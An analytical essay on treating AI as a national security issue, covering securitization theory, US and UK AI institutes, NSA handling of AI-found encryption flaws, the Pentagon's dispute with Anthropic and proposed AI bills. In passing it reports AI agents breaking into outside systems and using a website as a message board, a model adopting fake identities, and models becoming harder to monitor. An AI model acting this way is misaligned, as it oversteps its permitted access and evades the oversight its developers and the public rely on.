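Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of treating AI as a security issue depends less on whether officials want to protect the nation or humanity than on which danger they fear and what they do about it. Most governments would suffer from an engineered germ or an uncontrollable AI system, so they have a reason to cooperate against either, but they have no such shared interest in one country's victory. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that many useful rules don't need to be presented as security measures. Biden's order required developers of the largest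 models to report on their training and test results, and regulators already ask for similar information about drugs and aircraft.

### Protecting the nation or humanity

Nathan Sears argued in *Existential Security* (2020) that security policy should put the survival of humanity first, and that a national security approach could make threats to humanity worse. He developed this idea in a dissertation on why governments so often fail to act on dangers that could destroy civilization. Its abstract appears in a memorial, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

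Sears's answer starts from the fact that no world authority can act for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the same danger. In one, the technology threatens everyone, and the remedy is shared restraint. In the other, the threat is a foreign country that might use the technology, and the remedy is to stay ahead of it. When the second account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, and cooperation fails. Sears thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much domestic influence each account's supporters had, and what leaders themselves believed. He tested the theory on the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

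Critics used this theory against Aschenbrenner's essay soon after he published it. He had written that superintelligence was "a matter of national security, and the United States must win". By one count, the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The critics objected that he presented a race with China as inevitable and dismissed a pause in AI development with hardly any argument. In their view, the essay could help start the race he predicted. If China came to believe that an American project would make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack first.

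Aschenbrenner had a safety argument for racing. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe, but one or two months would not. Some readers who shared the critics' worries still saw no realistic alternative. They thought national security officials might persuade Republicans who distrusted other advocates of AI safety. The critics replied that governments seldom use a lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany surrendered.

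Sears's historical evidence is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the same treaty to support national measures. They argue that governments first gave up biological weapons because they thought this would make their own countries safer, and negotiated the ban afterwards. The ozone treaty also fits poorly with the view that governments must see an existential threat before they act, since many Americans saw ozone loss mainly as a health hazard.

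It is also hard to separate the effect of language from the effect of rivalry. Two hostile governments will probably describe a new technology in national terms and refuse to cooperate on it, but they might refuse even if their officials chose different words. Sears allowed for this by including the balance of power among his causes, which means that advocates can do less to change the result by talking about humanity. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds the existing explanations for failures over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing. It looks instead at how people think about time, because calling something an existential threat means claiming that humanity's time could run out.

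Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question the goal of protecting all of humanity. They point out that somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's interest and what protecting it requires. In practice this would probably be a small group of powerful states and experts, who could present their own interests as everyone's. Security ideas and institutions also developed around the state, so applying them to all of humanity might extend secrecy, surveillance and emergency powers to the whole world. As a warning, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has considered worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilization.

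### How dangerous technologies become permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why countries still have nuclear weapons. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how much control it needs.

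Nuclear weapons also persist because they seem to make major wars less frequent, although a nuclear war would be far worse than any earlier war. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves for four years faces a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century is 63%. Rendall, a political scientist at Nottingham, calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because each government receives most of the benefit while it is in office and leaves most of the danger to its successors.

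The disagreement of the 1940s has a clear parallel in AI, because experts still dispute how dangerous AI is while companies, hospitals and armies are coming to depend on it. The parallel with deterrence is less certain, because it holds only if the danger keeps returning. Many people think humanity has to get through the danger of superintelligence only once, by making sure the first such system is safe. But if every new generation of AI needs new safety work, each step could bring large profits and only a small chance of disaster, and developers would always be tempted to take another. Reversing course could also be harder than nuclear disarmament. Governments own the world's nuclear weapons and could agree to dismantle them, but with AI they would also have to stop private companies and everyone who had copied a model.

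## Which of the same effects can be seen in AI policy so far?

By early 2025 many writers on AI expected national security agencies to take charge of it. In March of that year Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that this had hardly begun and was not inevitable. He used "securitization" to mean any shift of decisions about developing or using AI from civilians and companies to the national security establishment. This definition concerns who makes the decisions, so it is closer to the test of civilian control than to the Copenhagen School's test, which is whether an audience has accepted a claim of danger.

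His evidence came mostly from Washington. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defense budget, and the Pentagon had not hired leading researchers or bought AI chips on a large scale. When President Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits, although a military argument would have been easy to make. China's government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than like weapons contractors.

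Leicht also saw reasons why this might last. Ordinary customers and investors were already paying for progress in AI, so the government didn't need to. A takeover would be expensive, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out. Leicht suspected that many people predicted a takeover because it would suit them. AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out newer competitors. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. The prediction could come true as other people adapted their proposals to fit it.

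He thought this would be dangerous because officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret capabilities, and could avoid public debate by declaring decisions about AI a matter of national security. He also called the change irreversible, because information would stay secret and the Pentagon would defend its new budgets. The climate case suggests that he overstated this, since the Trump administration canceled the Pentagon's climate research within months of taking office. But few large companies depended on that research, whereas AI companies would fight to keep their military contracts.

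### The effect of Mythos

Leicht accepted that an outside shock could overcome all these obstacles. One came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is exceptionally good at hacking. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes "a remarkable shift" in the Trump administration afterwards. For months before, officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws.

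In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", but on 29 September he and the heads of the leading companies agreed on a voluntary safety accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in between, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down; and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

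This sequence suggests that new capabilities changed policy more than security language did. The National Security Commission's 2019 report and Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay both used security language, but neither led the government to restrict an American model. The White House first asked a company to restrict one in June 2026, less than three months after the Mythos announcement. Security language may still have influenced which officials responded, although the NSA would probably have been interested in a model that finds software flaws anyway.

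### Money for testing and money for weapons

The British government gave the body that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. By 2025, the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. This funding cannot be an effect of the security label, because the government did not put "security" in the institute's name until February 2025.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST, according to a letter from House members published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center in November as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

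The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million, according to a June 2026 presentation by NIST (2026). NIST justified the increase as a way to speed up innovation and help American technology dominate foreign competitors. The House members similarly wrote of keeping the country's "edge". Rivalry with other countries may therefore have helped CAISI, but more as an economic argument than as a warning of danger. Support for a larger budget also came before Mythos. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

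Military spending on AI is much larger. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, 20 times CAISI's 2026 allocation. It also requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, more than a thousand times that allocation. These figures show that AI has attracted much more security money as a weapon than as a danger. They don't show how much less important officials considered safety, because most of the request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which cost far more than software tests. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones in huge numbers, probably explains more of that spending than anything people said about AI.

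Rules on military AI also pass Congress more easily. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that legislators passed rules on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, while broader technology bills ran into partisan disagreement. Those rules were part of the defense bill that Congress passes every year, so they needed less support of their own.

### New names for the two institutes

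On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that this was a dangerous narrowing. In English, "security" suggests protection from an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that fail on their own. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. The critics feared that the institute would study only misuse, which they compared to worrying about who is flying an airplane but not whether the airplane is safe.

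The UK AI Security Institute has continued to work on accidents and loss of control, which can happen without a human attacker. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It has also continued to publish unwelcome findings about American models. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), one report in 2026 described an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities". In December 2026, the institute reported that advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning.

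National security analysts can fit such problems into their usual methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) estimates risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, as defense planners often do. The report argues that weak oversight of a powerful AI system is at first a vulnerability, but that the system itself becomes a threat if people lose control of it. A security approach can therefore cover more than misuse if the people using it want it to.

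In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also told the renamed center to focus on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems. By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research.

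Party politics explains the dropped subjects better than security thinking does. American conservatives associated "AI safety" with rules about bias and speech, which Vice President JD Vance had attacked at a summit in Paris three days before the British announcement. Both governments then stressed security, but the British institute kept publishing its work on alignment while the American center stopped, so the new emphasis alone cannot explain why the American center did so.

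### A warning about encryption

In November 2026 people speculated that AI companies were hiding ways to break the encryption that protects the internet. On 28 November Cook (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. Cook is a mathematician who advises companies on cryptography, but like everyone else outside the AI companies and the government, he could only guess. A week later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses.

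Three federal bodies, including the NSA, warned on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. Outsiders could not check, because neither the government nor the companies had named the affected algorithms.

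The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The evidence for the request comes mainly from unnamed sources.

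The companies' joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), said researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. It did not mention a pause. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years early. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

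The statement also cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an article that Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published the day before. She argues that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose dangerous findings but should not slow the research itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that a few American companies can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves, so a pause might only give rivals time to catch up. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but she would gain little from hiding flaws that its customers might need to know about.

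A short pause could still be sensible. If the work is at risk of theft, each new result gives a thief more to steal. Banks and hospitals also need time to replace old systems. This argument weakens the longer a pause lasts, because a foreign laboratory may find the same vulnerability without stealing anything.

Withholding the methods was reasonable, since attackers could have used them against systems still in use. Anthropic had been more open in July about two less dangerous results, neither of which affected systems in use. It published them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so outsiders could examine them. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but that experts often have to study a subtler improvement. For the December findings, the public has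 to rely on what the companies and the government say.

The reported request also went further than the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, which covered only publication and let authors appeal to an outside committee. It is closer to the pause that influenza researchers accepted during the H5N1 dispute, although that debate was public and these discussions stayed secret for months. No independent body is known to have reviewed the request.

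Because the NSA breaks foreign codes, it might have wanted to keep these weaknesses secret for its own use, as it once did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. To its credit, this time it urged a quick move to safer encryption. The danger justified some secrecy, whether or not anyone had called AI a security issue. But the government relies on the NSA for this expertise, so the decisions went to an agency that the public can barely observe.

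### Who may use the strongest models

In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. No government is known to have required this restriction. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the program had grown to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. They included operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

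In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. In September, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of a later model, Astra, to trusted testers after deciding that these abilities had reached a "critical" level.

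Commercial interests also influence such decisions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that their models were safe. A limited release can do both, because it shows caution and advertises how powerful the model is. But the hacking abilities were real, and a company with purely commercial motives would probably have sold them more widely.

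Limiting who can use a model is different from hiding what it has done. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. Irwin recounts that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks before Reuters revealed it in September but "kept it under wraps". No government is known to have asked for this silence, and the company had its own reputation to protect. Later in September, civil society organizations complained in a letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published, that AI companies had not been "fully transparent" about loss-of-control incidents, and asked for mandatory independent audits. A law could require companies to disclose such incidents without revealing anything useful to a hacker, so classification is not what prevents disclosure.

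State secrecy has also grown. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", but calls the administration's handling of the encryption findings smart. The reviews may have kept dangerous models off the market. But researchers cannot learn from a rejected model's faults if nobody publishes them, and voters cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike. These hidden reviews come closer than any other event of 2026 to what Leicht predicted.

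### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic was the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Its contract barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses", according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all government agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials had normally used for foreign suppliers they did not trust.

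The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide what soldiers may do. It said a general should not have to ask a company for permission during an operation. Anthropic answered that its models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons alone. It also said the law had not kept up with AI, which can build a detailed record of a person's life from data the government may legally buy. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon, then amended it after public criticism to add protections against domestic surveillance.

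Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stand. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law.

The designation is the clearest example of an extraordinary measure in American AI policy. Hegseth used a power meant for protecting military systems from sabotage to punish a domestic company in a contract dispute. He had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide its technology. The two actions seem inconsistent, because they treat the same product as both an unacceptable risk and essential to national defense. *NSA reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos*, an April article, says that the agency was using the model despite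 Trump's order. The agency's teams that test systems by attacking them had lost access by June.

Money and party politics contributed to the quarrel. Officials close to Trump had accused Anthropic of being hostile to the administration, and rival companies wanted the work. But without security law, Hegseth could only have canceled the contract and hired another supplier. The label let him threaten Anthropic's business with every other military contractor.

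The dispute is harder to judge on civilian control. Hegseth and Trump are civilians, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. Most people would not want a business to have a permanent veto over military policy. But a defense secretary should not settle questions about domestic surveillance by threatening a supplier. Congress could set limits on both uses that would bind the Pentagon and every company.

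### An intelligence chief takes charge

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI. Its two heads are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian agency that protects consumers and competition, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

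Clayton is a lawyer who previously ran the agency that regulates the stock market, and his background is not in intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations and companies. The group also began to set rules, and in early December it gave the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

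Even so, this is AI policy's weakest result on the test of civilian control. An official whose main job is intelligence now has a large say over matters such as jobs and consumer safety. The White House had also asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing center to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, and he calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. Dennis Blair gave the same reason in 2009 for letting the NSA lead on cybersecurity.

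The NSA also wants AI for its own work. One of its officials told Defense One (2026) in August that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. An agency that hopes to use a model may judge it differently from one that only tests it. The NSA's spying has sometimes created a similar conflict with its duty to protect American networks.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises fewer concerns about civilian control. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, reported by DefenseScoop, sets out a plan to unite the military's drone programs under the command by October 2027. Armies normally reorganize to use new weapons, and drones have changed how they fight whether or not anyone considers AI a threat to humanity. The command would be a serious concern only if it gained authority over civilian AI, and no known part of the plan gives it that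 authority.

### Bills for a civilian regulator

Congress passed no major AI safety law in 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, which left AI safety policy to the White House. In June, a House committee had advanced a smaller bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

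By early December, three larger proposals were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
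| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before release |
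| Limits on how fast AI improves | No | No | The government could set them |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would formalize what the Trump administration already does. But a law would apply the same procedure to every company, and courts and Congress could review the results. Like the Computer Security Act of 1987, this would be a partial desecuritization, because the government would still treat AI as dangerous but return decisions about it to ordinary law.

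The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also allow CAISI to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to require meaningful human involvement in AI research, in effect letting it ban fully automated research. These powers restrict American companies and deal mainly with loss of control, so they would not follow naturally from a framing concerned only with foreign enemies.

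Party politics and the year's incidents explain the timing of these bills at least as well as security arguments do. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats put forward competing plans in October because they expected to win Congress, which they did the next month. Some Republicans had also moved toward regulation. Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. The September letter to the Senate cited national security, but it began with the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

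A Commerce Department regulator would also need staff. Even with the $28 million the administration has requested, CAISI could have legal authority but too few staff to use it, as the National Bureau of Standards did after 1987. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would still depend heavily on the NSA to test the strongest models.
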